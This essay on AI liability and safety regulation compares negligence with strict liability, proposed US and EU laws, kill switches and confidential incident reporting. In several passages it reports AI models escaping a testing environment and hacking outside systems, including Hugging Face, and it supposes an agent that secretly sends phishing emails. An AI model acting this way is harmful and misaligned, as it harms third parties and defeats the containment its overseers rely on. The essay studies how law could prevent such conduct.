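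In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence, the only kind of tort liability that already clearly applies to AI developers. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can cover the decision to release a model, because releasing one with a large remaining risk can be described as releasing models carelessly just as easily as releasing too many. Courts have made such judgments before. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

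Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, and found none. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. A company that admitted to releasing a model it could not make safe would risk punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish.

This is a good answer to the claim that negligence law *cannot* apply to the decision to release a product, but it is less clear that the law often would. A drug too harmful for anyone to take is an extreme case, whereas most AI models are useful to most of their users. A jury would probably find it easier to fault a company for skipping a test than for selling a popular product.

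Weil's alternative also has legal problems. Courts have generally refused to apply the dynamite rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them, and under the current *Restatement* the rule does not cover activities in common use. Building powerful models will be harder to call uncommon as more companies do it. A legislature could remove both obstacles by statute.

### Cost and innovation

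Strict liability can also stop sales that are worth making. In the small hospital example, the company would earn 8. If the dosing system also brings benefits worth 10 to people who pay the company nothing, the total benefit is 18. That is more than the total cost of 13, so the sale should go ahead. Under strict liability the company would still have to pay 13 to earn 8, so it would not sell, whereas under negligence it would pay only 3 and make the sale.

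Ramakrishnan expects such unpaid benefits to be especially large for general-purpose models, and thinks strict liability would affect individual answers as well as whole products. For example, if a developer must pay whenever someone uses its model's answer about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine for self-harm, it will want the model to refuse such questions far more often than is good for everyone else. Few people would want a developer to pay when someone uses programming skills learned from its model to steal cryptocurrency.

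Shavell proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that even a generously subsidised developer would gain by suppressing each risky answer. To change that, the subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and it is hard to imagine a government running such a scheme well.

Weil is less worried about innovation. If the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, developers should be willing to continue at about the same pace, and their customers should be willing to pay the higher prices that result from liability. Liability would slow developers down only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when society should want them to slow down. But this argument covers only benefits that customers pay for, and Ramakrishnan is worried about the benefits they don't pay for. One of his examples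 is vaccines, some of which liability has probably driven off the market or made scarcer.

Weil's argument is strongest when the victims are not the developer's customers. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) points out that customers hurt by an AI product can take their business elsewhere, which gives the developer some reason to protect them. The developer has no such reason to protect a stranger whose bank account an AI agent might empty, so without liability or some other policy, it would spend too little on that protection.

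In the same essay, Weil answers Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supports a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Frazier worries that small developers would have to track dozens of state liability laws, and that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to apply them consistently. Weil replies that strict liability doesn't prescribe measures that could differ from state to state, so developers have the same task in every state, which is to make their systems safe enough to be worth the expected damages. He considers the lack of expertise a reason to prefer liability, because companies know more about their own systems than any regulator does. Liability also doesn't require politicians to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, since damages depend on the harm that occurs. Weil probably overstates the uniformity, though, since states could still disagree about which harms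 count and how much to award for them.

### Proving the missing precaution

A liability rule can't do much if victims can't win. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution and that this failure caused the injury. If an AI model gives someone dangerous advice, a victim who proves that the developer skimped on testing must also show that more testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have found and fixed the fault. Weil thinks this will often be impossible, because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings.

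In the dosing example, a company that takes no care has a 15 percent chance of an accident, against 10 percent with moderate care, so moderate care would have prevented a third of its accidents. If courts could tell which third, the company would expect to pay 5 in damages, and spending 3 on care would still be worthwhile. But if all the accidents look alike, each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that the missing tests made a difference. Civil courts normally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so every victim would lose and the company would save the 3 it would have spent on care.

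Courts sometimes relax the requirement to prove that carelessness caused the harm. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which concerned a woman who developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital had her take twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to prove that the overdose, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Calabresi, who had by then moved from Yale to the federal bench, ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. Under this rule, the careless company in the dosing example would pay for all its accidents, an expected 15, so it would prefer to spend 3 on care.

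Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to help victims prove carelessness. If a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer without further evidence that the developer was negligent. The developer could still try to prove that it had been careful.

Weil prefers a statute and helped design one, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. The user could not have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented it. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have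 foreseen that conduct.

Ramakrishnan's negligence proposal and Weil's strict liability proposal are closer than their names suggest. Both would help victims when a model does something that would clearly be wrongful if a human did it, and neither would make a developer pay just because somebody misused a helpful answer. They differ when a developer took every reasonable precaution and its model stole from people anyway. Weil would make the developer pay, while Ramakrishnan would let it try to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for a few egregious malfunctions, so even this disagreement is partly one of degree.

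Under strict liability, victims don't have to identify a missing precaution, but they must still trace the harm to the system. Suppose only half of them do so and sue. The company's costs under strict liability become 7.5 with no care, 8 with moderate care and 10 with high care, so it takes no care. Under negligence, with *Zuchowicz*'s generous approach to causation, the same company would expect to pay 7.5 if it were careless and 3 if it were careful. It would take care, because doing so removes all of its liability rather than part of it. When many victims can't trace the harm or don't sue, a negligence rule can therefore encourage more care than strict liability, provided that courts are good at recognising carelessness.

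Liability can also give companies a reason to avoid creating evidence. A test that finds a fault may later help prove that the company knew about it. Similarly, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims often cannot show which model an attacker used. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this problem with published models worse, since under negligence choosing a riskier kind of release might itself count as careless. He does not think either rule solves it. He defends negligence as the best foundation for tort law here, but concludes that the government also needs to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks before any harm occurs.

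### The law in late 2026

The Trump administration favors liability, largely as an alternative to regulation. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

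Legal experts told Eastland that the existing laws may not be strong enough. Courts have set few precedents on how careful an AI company has to be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who gave an agent its instructions. This uncertainty weakens deterrence as well as compensation, because a company can aim for moderate care only if it has some idea how much care courts will require. One small point is settled in California, where defendants can no longer escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

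Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gaps, including the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court under principles borrowed from product liability. Ordinary product liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. A statute based on the same principles might not apply when a model breaks into another company's computers during testing, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, unless the drafters provided for such cases.

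Hawley announced another bill in September 2026, after AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside systems. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. By October 1, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced it (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). The senators behind the push argued, as the economists do, that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

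Recklessness is a lenient standard, because a company that never tested its agent might be negligent but not reckless. The bill could help some victims if it were added to state negligence law, but it would leave many of them worse off if it replaced that law. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also warned that hacking laws may be hard to use against AI companies because prosecutors often have to prove intent.

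Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, also proposed that autumn, is meant to help third parties sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a duty of care for developers. Their proposal would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would apply the negligence standard before an accident instead of after one. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If "state AI laws" included ordinary state tort law, victims could lose the ability to sue under it.

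The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have made claims easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did.

In October 2026, the European Parliament argued about reviving the directive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets requirements for companies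 to meet before any harm occurs, and those requirements do not by themselves compensate anyone who is injured.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, but not negligence, and a court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a bank or hospital if an AI agent hacked its systems.

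Manufacturers can still generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. AI developers will presumably try this defence when a model fails in a way that nobody had seen before. Courts would then have to decide whether years of general warnings about alignment failures made the particular defect discoverable.

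## The case for required safety measures

A court considers whether a company should have discovered a defect only after an accident has happened. A safety rule applies before then, and inspectors can enforce it without waiting for a victim to sue.

People who favour such rules can agree that preventing accidents takes better-designed systems. They want a law as well because engineers rarely control the budget or the release date. A law can make the company build the safer system, just as California makes builders install sprinklers.

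### Controls that do not depend on attention

Safety specialists rank precautions by how well they generally work. A standard ranking is the *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the American government's research institute for workplace safety. The workplace examples below are from NIOSH, and the last column applies the ranking to the system that recommends drug doses.

| Level, most effective first | In a workplace | With the dosing system |
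|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Don't use AI for children's doses |
| Substitution | Print with plant-based inks instead of solvent-based ones | Use a simple dose calculator instead |
| Engineering controls | Install barriers or ventilation | Fit a drug pump that cannot exceed a safe maximum for the child's weight |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and give them enough rest | Train nurses to question unusual doses |
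| Personal protective equipment | Wear respirators and hard hats | Keep an antidote on the ward (a loose equivalent) |

The institute says the top three levels work "without significant human interaction". If the pump cannot deliver ten times the right dose, the child is safe from that overdose even when the nurse is exhausted. Training helps only if the nurse remembers it at that moment, and an antidote helps only if somebody notices the overdose in time.

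NIOSH adds that the best engineering controls are part of the original design, stop users from interfering with them and don't make the work harder. Uber's emergency brake fell short of the last two criteria, because engineers could switch it off and had a reason to.

Engineering controls can also cost more at the start than training or protective equipment, although they tend to cost less to run. Elimination and substitution are easiest while a product is still being designed. A company in a hurry may therefore choose training first and find later that a redesign is too expensive, which is a reason for a rule to apply early.

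NIOSH can only give advice, but OSHA, which enforces workplace safety law, has made part of the ranking mandatory. Its respirator standard requires employers to control harmful dust and fumes through engineering as far as feasible, and to rely on respirators only where that isn't enough.

### When rules work better than liability

Steven Shavell, the economist behind the model of care, concluded in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) that whether a society should prefer rules to liability depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

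A regulator who knows less than the company may require the wrong precautions, which is a reason to prefer liability for frontier AI. Weil thinks AI regulators do know less, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect that gap to last. But they also point out that how strongly liability deters a company depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. If ten developers assess similar models and one wrongly thinks the danger is negligible, that developer will probably release first, and the prospect of paying damages will deter it least.

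The case for safety rules is stronger when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. A company can lose no more than it owns, so if a disaster would already bankrupt it, the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent one ten times larger. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider full liability unfair.

Another reason to favour rules, though a less consistent one, is that those who cause harm may escape a lawsuit. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Other harms are spread thinly over many people, or, like election interference, don't amount to an injury that a court would recognise. Even a victim with a good case may wait years for a judgment. But a dramatic accident at a well-known laboratory would be fairly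 easy to trace, and lawyers would be eager to take the case.

Liability usually costs less to administer than safety rules, because courts get involved only after harm, while a regulator must pay inspectors even in years when nothing goes wrong. Frontier AI is unusual because only a handful of companies develop it. A regulator would need expensive specialists, but they would have few companies to inspect. This advantage would disappear if the rules also covered every business that adapts a small model.

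For frontier AI, then, companies' inability to pay for the harm they cause and their chances of escaping lawsuits both favor rules. Their greater knowledge of the risks favors liability, and cost slightly favors rules if few companies are covered. Counting the factors on each side doesn't settle the matter, because companies' inability to pay is a weak reason for rules if the regulator has no idea what to require. Van der Merwe and colleagues nonetheless say they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They would prefer both, with tort law filling the gap until regulation arrives and supplementing it afterwards.

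Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, reached a similar view about risky activities in general. He found that either liability or regulation can work better than the other, but that using both is generally best. The dosing example can show why. As before, moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance of an accident from 15 to 10 percent, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent. Suppose three companies sell dosing systems, and an accident would do harm of 50 with the vitamin system, 100 with the ordinary drug system and 400 with the chemotherapy system, all in thousands of dollars. The regulator cannot tell the systems apart, so it has to write one rule for all of them. Courts apply strict liability, but half the victims never sue.

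| Law | Care for vitamins | Care for ordinary drugs | Care for chemotherapy | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | None | None | None | 82.5 |
| Rule requiring moderate care | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | 64 |
| Rule requiring high care | High | High | High | 62 |
| Liability alone | None | None | High | 60.5 |
| Liability and the moderate rule | Moderate | Moderate | High | 59 |
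| Best possible | None | Moderate | High | 58.5 |

Liability alone works for the chemotherapy system, where damages are so large that even half of them is worth avoiding, but the company selling the ordinary system finds it cheaper to take no care. A rule requiring moderate care corrects that and wastes only 0.5 on the vitamin system. Liability also allows the rule to be milder, because without liability the better single rule would require high care.

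The example bears on a dispute about whether obeying a rule should protect a company from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes and that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful businesses. They think meeting a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability altogether. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that this protection would remove the reason to do more than the rule requires, and could stop safety practice from improving while people still understand little about AI safety. In the example, full protection would lead the chemotherapy company to drop to moderate care, and the total cost would rise from 59 to 64. But the example leaves out mistakes by courts, which are the reason for the protection.

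### What a regulator has to know

A rule can require a specific technology, such as network isolation wherever a company trains an agent that can run its own code. An inspector can check this easily. But the regulator has to know beforehand that isolation works, that it is worth the inconvenience to researchers, and that no better method is about to replace it.

A performance standard sets the result and leaves the method to the company. For example, a regulator could require that a dosing system recommend a dangerous dose less than once in 100,000 cases. The regulator would not need to understand the software, but it would need a good way to measure the result, which is difficult when failures are rare. To be 95 percent confident of meeting this standard, the company would have to run about 300,000 representative cases without a failure. That may be feasible for drug doses, but nobody can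 say what the representative cases would be for an agent that might break out of a laboratory in some unforeseen way.

The law could also require a company to manage the risk but let it decide most of the details. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied rules of this kind in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. The approach makes most sense where companies differ too much for a regulator to prescribe one technology and where results are hard to measure, and both conditions hold for frontier AI.

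One demanding form of this is the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law requires one for offshore oil platforms. A developer that wanted to use a new agent internally might argue that the agent could do little damage even if it reached the internet, and support this with tests of its hacking skills. If the tests showed that the agent was a good hacker, the developer would need a different argument, perhaps that the agent could not reach the internet. The developer might then cite its network isolation and a report from outside experts who had tried to defeat it, and a reviewer would look for the weakest step in the argument.

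The regulator needs people who can tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one, even though it does not have to know the right precautions in advance. Coglianese and Lazer warn that it is often unclear what counts as good management, and that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged that such strategies can help protect the environment but are probably not reliable enough to be society's main approach. A safety case could easily become a long document that nobody outside the company can challenge.

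A licence or permit forbids an activity until the regulator approves it. A law might, for instance, require a permit to train a model above a certain level of capability. The regulator still needs a basis for approval, so a licence usually incorporates a required technology, a test or a safety case. A licence changes the default, because the company has to wait if the evidence is inconclusive. A permit to train is especially demanding, since the regulator must judge a model that does not exist yet.

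### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a testing environment that month and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut down the whole system. Depending on the threat, the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to limit a model's capabilities or access to it, suspend it or shut it down completely.

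This is mostly a performance standard, since it specifies what the switch must do and not how to build it. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. Even the lower maximum is more than the smallest covered company would earn from its systems, which is about $1.4 million a day, but a much larger company might be able to afford it.

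A kill switch can limit an accident but does not prevent one from starting. Although it looks like an engineering control, it depends partly on human attention, because somebody has to notice the problem and decide to press it. A federal order to use the switch could easily come too late to stop a model that hacks quickly. A developer also could not shut down copies that other people had already downloaded.

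### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a broader plan on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier.

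Parekh (2026) gives the details in the newsletter commentary *AI*. Developers would have to assess each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or government-licensed outside testers would check for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do. The government could block a model that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards, and could stop training runs as well as releases. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. Amodei would let states go further than the federal law, and wants to build on state laws such as California's SB 53.

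The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A regulator could enforce a waiting period without knowing which safety techniques work, but it would have to define what counts as a new model and what counts as using it to help build another. The rule would give companies time, which they might not use well. Anthropic says that a separate delay, of at least six weeks before training its next model, helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, though the total does not separate serious issues from minor ones.

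Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it needs to stop. The gap between 14 days and 60 still illustrates the case for a law, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals a head start, while a legal waiting period would delay all the companies it covered equally. Amodei makes the same point: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

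David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the biggest companies. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but the many businesses making small custom models cannot. For example, if assessments and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 40 percent for one with $50 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues also think that companies can influence a single agency more easily than courts in many states.

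Lawmakers could answer the cost objection by exempting small developers, as the Kill Switch Act does. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption for start-ups would leave out some of those models.

Sacks would rather rely on existing liability law. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told AI companies to stop seeking an approval process that would replace liability law. Under Amodei's November plan, however, compliance would not shield companies from liability. The remaining disagreement is over whether liability is enough by itself, and Shavell's conditions suggest that it isn't for accidents that are too large for a company to pay for or too hard to trace.

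### Requiring the wrong things

The most serious problem for all these proposals is that nobody yet knows which measures would make very advanced AI safe, whereas legislators know what a sprinkler does. If legislators had written detailed AI rules when models only answered questions, they would probably have focused on harmful answers and overlooked agents that break into other companies' computers. A mistaken rule costs money, may make people feel safer than they are, and can take engineers away from more useful work.

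Even companies that want legislation have struggled to write it. In October, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company was still working out "if or how" its ideas on pacing could become policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei published an outline six weeks later, but an outline is easier to write than a statute. Legislatures also take a long time to correct their mistakes. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

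Defenders of performance and management rules reply that this objection applies mainly to rules that prescribe a technology. A law can instead require a result, or a convincing safety case, and let the methods change as researchers learn more. This is a good reply, but it shifts the difficulty to checking compliance. A performance standard still needs a valid test, and a safety case still needs a reviewer who can recognise a bad argument.

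If a developer cannot show that its next model is safe, a law that requires only a written assessment lets it describe the uncertainty and carry on, while a law that requires a permit makes it wait. Uncertainty is an argument against detailed technical rules, but it can also be an argument for licensing if a mistaken approval would be worse than a mistaken delay. For a dosing system, either mistake could kill patients, since a delay also deprives them of a useful product. For a model that might escape human control, many people would regard the mistaken approval as far worse.

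Some useful measures do not require solving the deeper problem. Engineers already know how to isolate a network, limit an agent's access to other systems and keep reliable logs. A legislature could require these measures now and review the list every year or two, though a persistent or very capable system might still defeat them.

The law could also require companies to report what goes wrong, which would give regulators some of the knowledge they lack. The Kill Switch Act would make developers report certain incidents and preserve records, including the model itself, for investigators. Moran had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. But reporting rules depend on people admitting their failures, and an honest report may become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that files it.

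## The case against blame

Many safety researchers think the law harms safety most by making people afraid to report their mistakes. They agree with engineers who attribute accidents to badly designed systems, and nobody can fix such a system without hearing how it fails.

The main ideas come from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, the British psychologist James Reason, and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how their explanations fit together.

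### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, workers at the plant were trying to clear a blocked water filter when the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance, so no water got through. The reactor heated up, and a relief valve opened to release the pressure, as it should have, but then it stuck open and cooling water poured out.

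A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators thought the valve had closed. Another instrument made it seem that the reactor had too much water, and the operators had learned in training to worry about overfilling, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

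Perrow built a theory on this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The plant had what he called interactive complexity. Its parts affected each other in ways that the designers had not planned and the operators could not see, so even a minor problem, such as a blocked filter or a misleading light, could have unexpected effects. The plant was also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure led to the next before anybody could work out what was happening. A university is complex too, but its problems can usually wait. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have an occasional serious accident however careful its staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact.

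This suggests that frightening operators would do little to prevent such accidents, and that engineers could not do much better. Perrow himself recommended abandoning nuclear power, which would reduce the activity level to zero. A legislature can decide to do that, but the engineers at a plant cannot.

James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) distinguishes active failures from latent ones. An active failure is a mistake by someone at the controls, such as cutting back the cooling water at Three Mile Island. A latent failure is a weakness built into the system earlier that does no harm until other things go wrong. The plant's latent failures included the training about overfilling and an indicator light that showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. If the company had fired the operators and changed nothing else, the next shift would have had the same light and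 the same training.

Latent failures mostly come from designers and managers, the people whom Schwartz thought liability could influence. Reason's theory is therefore a good argument against blaming the operator, but a much weaker one against holding the company liable.

In September 1977, the same kind of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was at low power, they found the problem in about twenty minutes, and nobody was hurt. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to warn other operators, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in time. This near miss shows how valuable such information can be, but it isn't evidence that fear suppresses it, because people did report the failure and the company was slow to act.

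### Why fear hides errors

Dekker's *Just Culture* (2007) deals with cases in which people do not speak up. A person who fears a penalty for mistakes can either make fewer of them or hide them. Near misses are easy to hide, unlike plane crashes, because often only one person knows about them and that person loses nothing by staying silent. The threat of a penalty then mainly discourages people from reporting near misses.

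Suppose the dosing system has a fault that occasionally produces a dangerous dose. Nurses catch 95 percent of these doses, and the other 5 percent injure a child. If the nurses report half of what they catch, the company has about a 90 percent chance of hearing about the fault before it injures anyone. If fear cuts reporting to one in fifty, that chance falls to about 28 percent. If fear also made the nurses vigilant enough to halve the share of dangerous doses they missed, the chance would still be only about 44 percent.

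The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much fear reduces reporting. Some evidence comes from Denmark, which in 2001 promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment for mistakes they reported, with exceptions. Reports rose from about 15 the year before to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so some of the increase may have come from the threat of legal penalties for not reporting.

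### Confidential reports in American aviation

AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from an American pilots' association, traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System to the investigation of a 1974 crash. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing in the same place. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

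Under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone may report a safety problem, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers. The reports go to NASA rather than to the FAA, because the FAA writes and enforces the rules that the reporter may have broken. NASA stamps the strip of the form that has the reporter's name and contact details and sends it back as a receipt, usually without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

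A report also protects the person who files it. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed the report within ten days, and the pilot has had no violation on record for five years.

| What the report describes | What NASA does | What the FAA can do |
|---|---|---|
| An inadvertent violation without an accident | Removes the names | Find a violation, but impose no penalty if the other conditions are met |
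| A deliberate violation that is not a crime | Removes the names | Penalise it, but only on evidence from elsewhere |
| An accident | Sends the report, with names, to the FAA and the crash investigators | Use the report and impose a penalty |
| A crime | Sends the report, with names, to the FAA and the Justice Department | Use the report and impose a penalty |

The waiver also excludes incidents that reveal a lack of competence. The FAA therefore waives penalties for careless pilots but usually not for reckless ones. In aviation law, an "accident" involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, so the system mainly protects people who report near misses. It doesn't stop the families of crash victims from suing an airline. American aviation has combined confidential reporting with liability for decades, which suggests that the two can coexist.

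The reporting system's effect on safety is hard to measure. Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, puts the total at more than 1.5 million reports since 1976, but that doesn't tell us how many accidents they prevented. Flying has become far safer over the same period, but aircraft have also become safer. The 1974 crash also led the FAA to require alarms that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

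It is also unclear how much the immunity increases reporting. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, asked whether it was the "vital provision". Confidentiality or concern for safety might bring in most of the reports without it. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the immunity, so it probably prompts at least some reports.

### Disclosure in hospitals

Medicine has more direct evidence that fear of blame can stop people from reporting mistakes. In the 1990s, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson studied eight nursing units and expected the best-run ones to have the fewest medication errors, but they had more on record. She thought nurses with approachable managers were more willing to admit mistakes. The sample was tiny, but the study suggests that a fall in reported errors may mean staff are admitting fewer of them.

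Yet fear does not explain most of the failures to report. In 2012 the inspector general of the American health department checked hospitals' incident records for cases of harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14 percent of the cases. In about 61 percent, staff did not think the event was something they should report. The remaining 25 percent were events that staff usually reported but had missed this time. Immunity would do little to help a nurse who does not realise that there is anything to report, but a clear list of reportable events might help.

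The University of Michigan's hospitals tested a related fear, that admitting errors invites lawsuits. From 2001 they began telling patients about mistakes and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no comparison hospitals, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the programme may not deserve all the credit. But openness clearly did not cause the flood of lawsuits that hospital lawyers might have predicted. The hospitals had no immunity and still paid when they were at fault. (Whether malpractice law makes patients safer is a separate question.)

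### Where forgiveness should stop

One objection to immunity is that it could protect a surgeon who operates drunk, or a company that knowingly ships a dangerous product and then files a frank report about it. Reason and Dekker both accept that some conduct deserves a penalty. Reason's test is whether another competent person in the same position might well have made the same mistake. If so, punishing the person who made it will teach the organisation very little. In a 2000 *British Medical Journal* article, he noted that investigators had judged about 90 percent of the aircraft maintenance lapses they examined to be blameless.

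Dekker is less confident that anyone can apply such a test fairly. Once a patient has died, the warning signs look obvious, and a choice that seemed ordinary at the time looks reckless. He therefore cares more about who applies the test than about how it is worded. A nurse may trust a panel of other nurses but not a prosecutor, and will report less if a prosecutor might judge the case.

A more serious problem arises when companies use an argument made for their employees. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude gains nothing by it, so forgiving the pilot removes very little deterrence. A company saves money by cutting its testing budget, so forgiving the company could remove most of its reason to pay for testing. Reason's test also does little to excuse a board of directors. Another board under the same competitive pressure might well have made the same decision, but that pressure is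 a reason for the law to discourage that decision.

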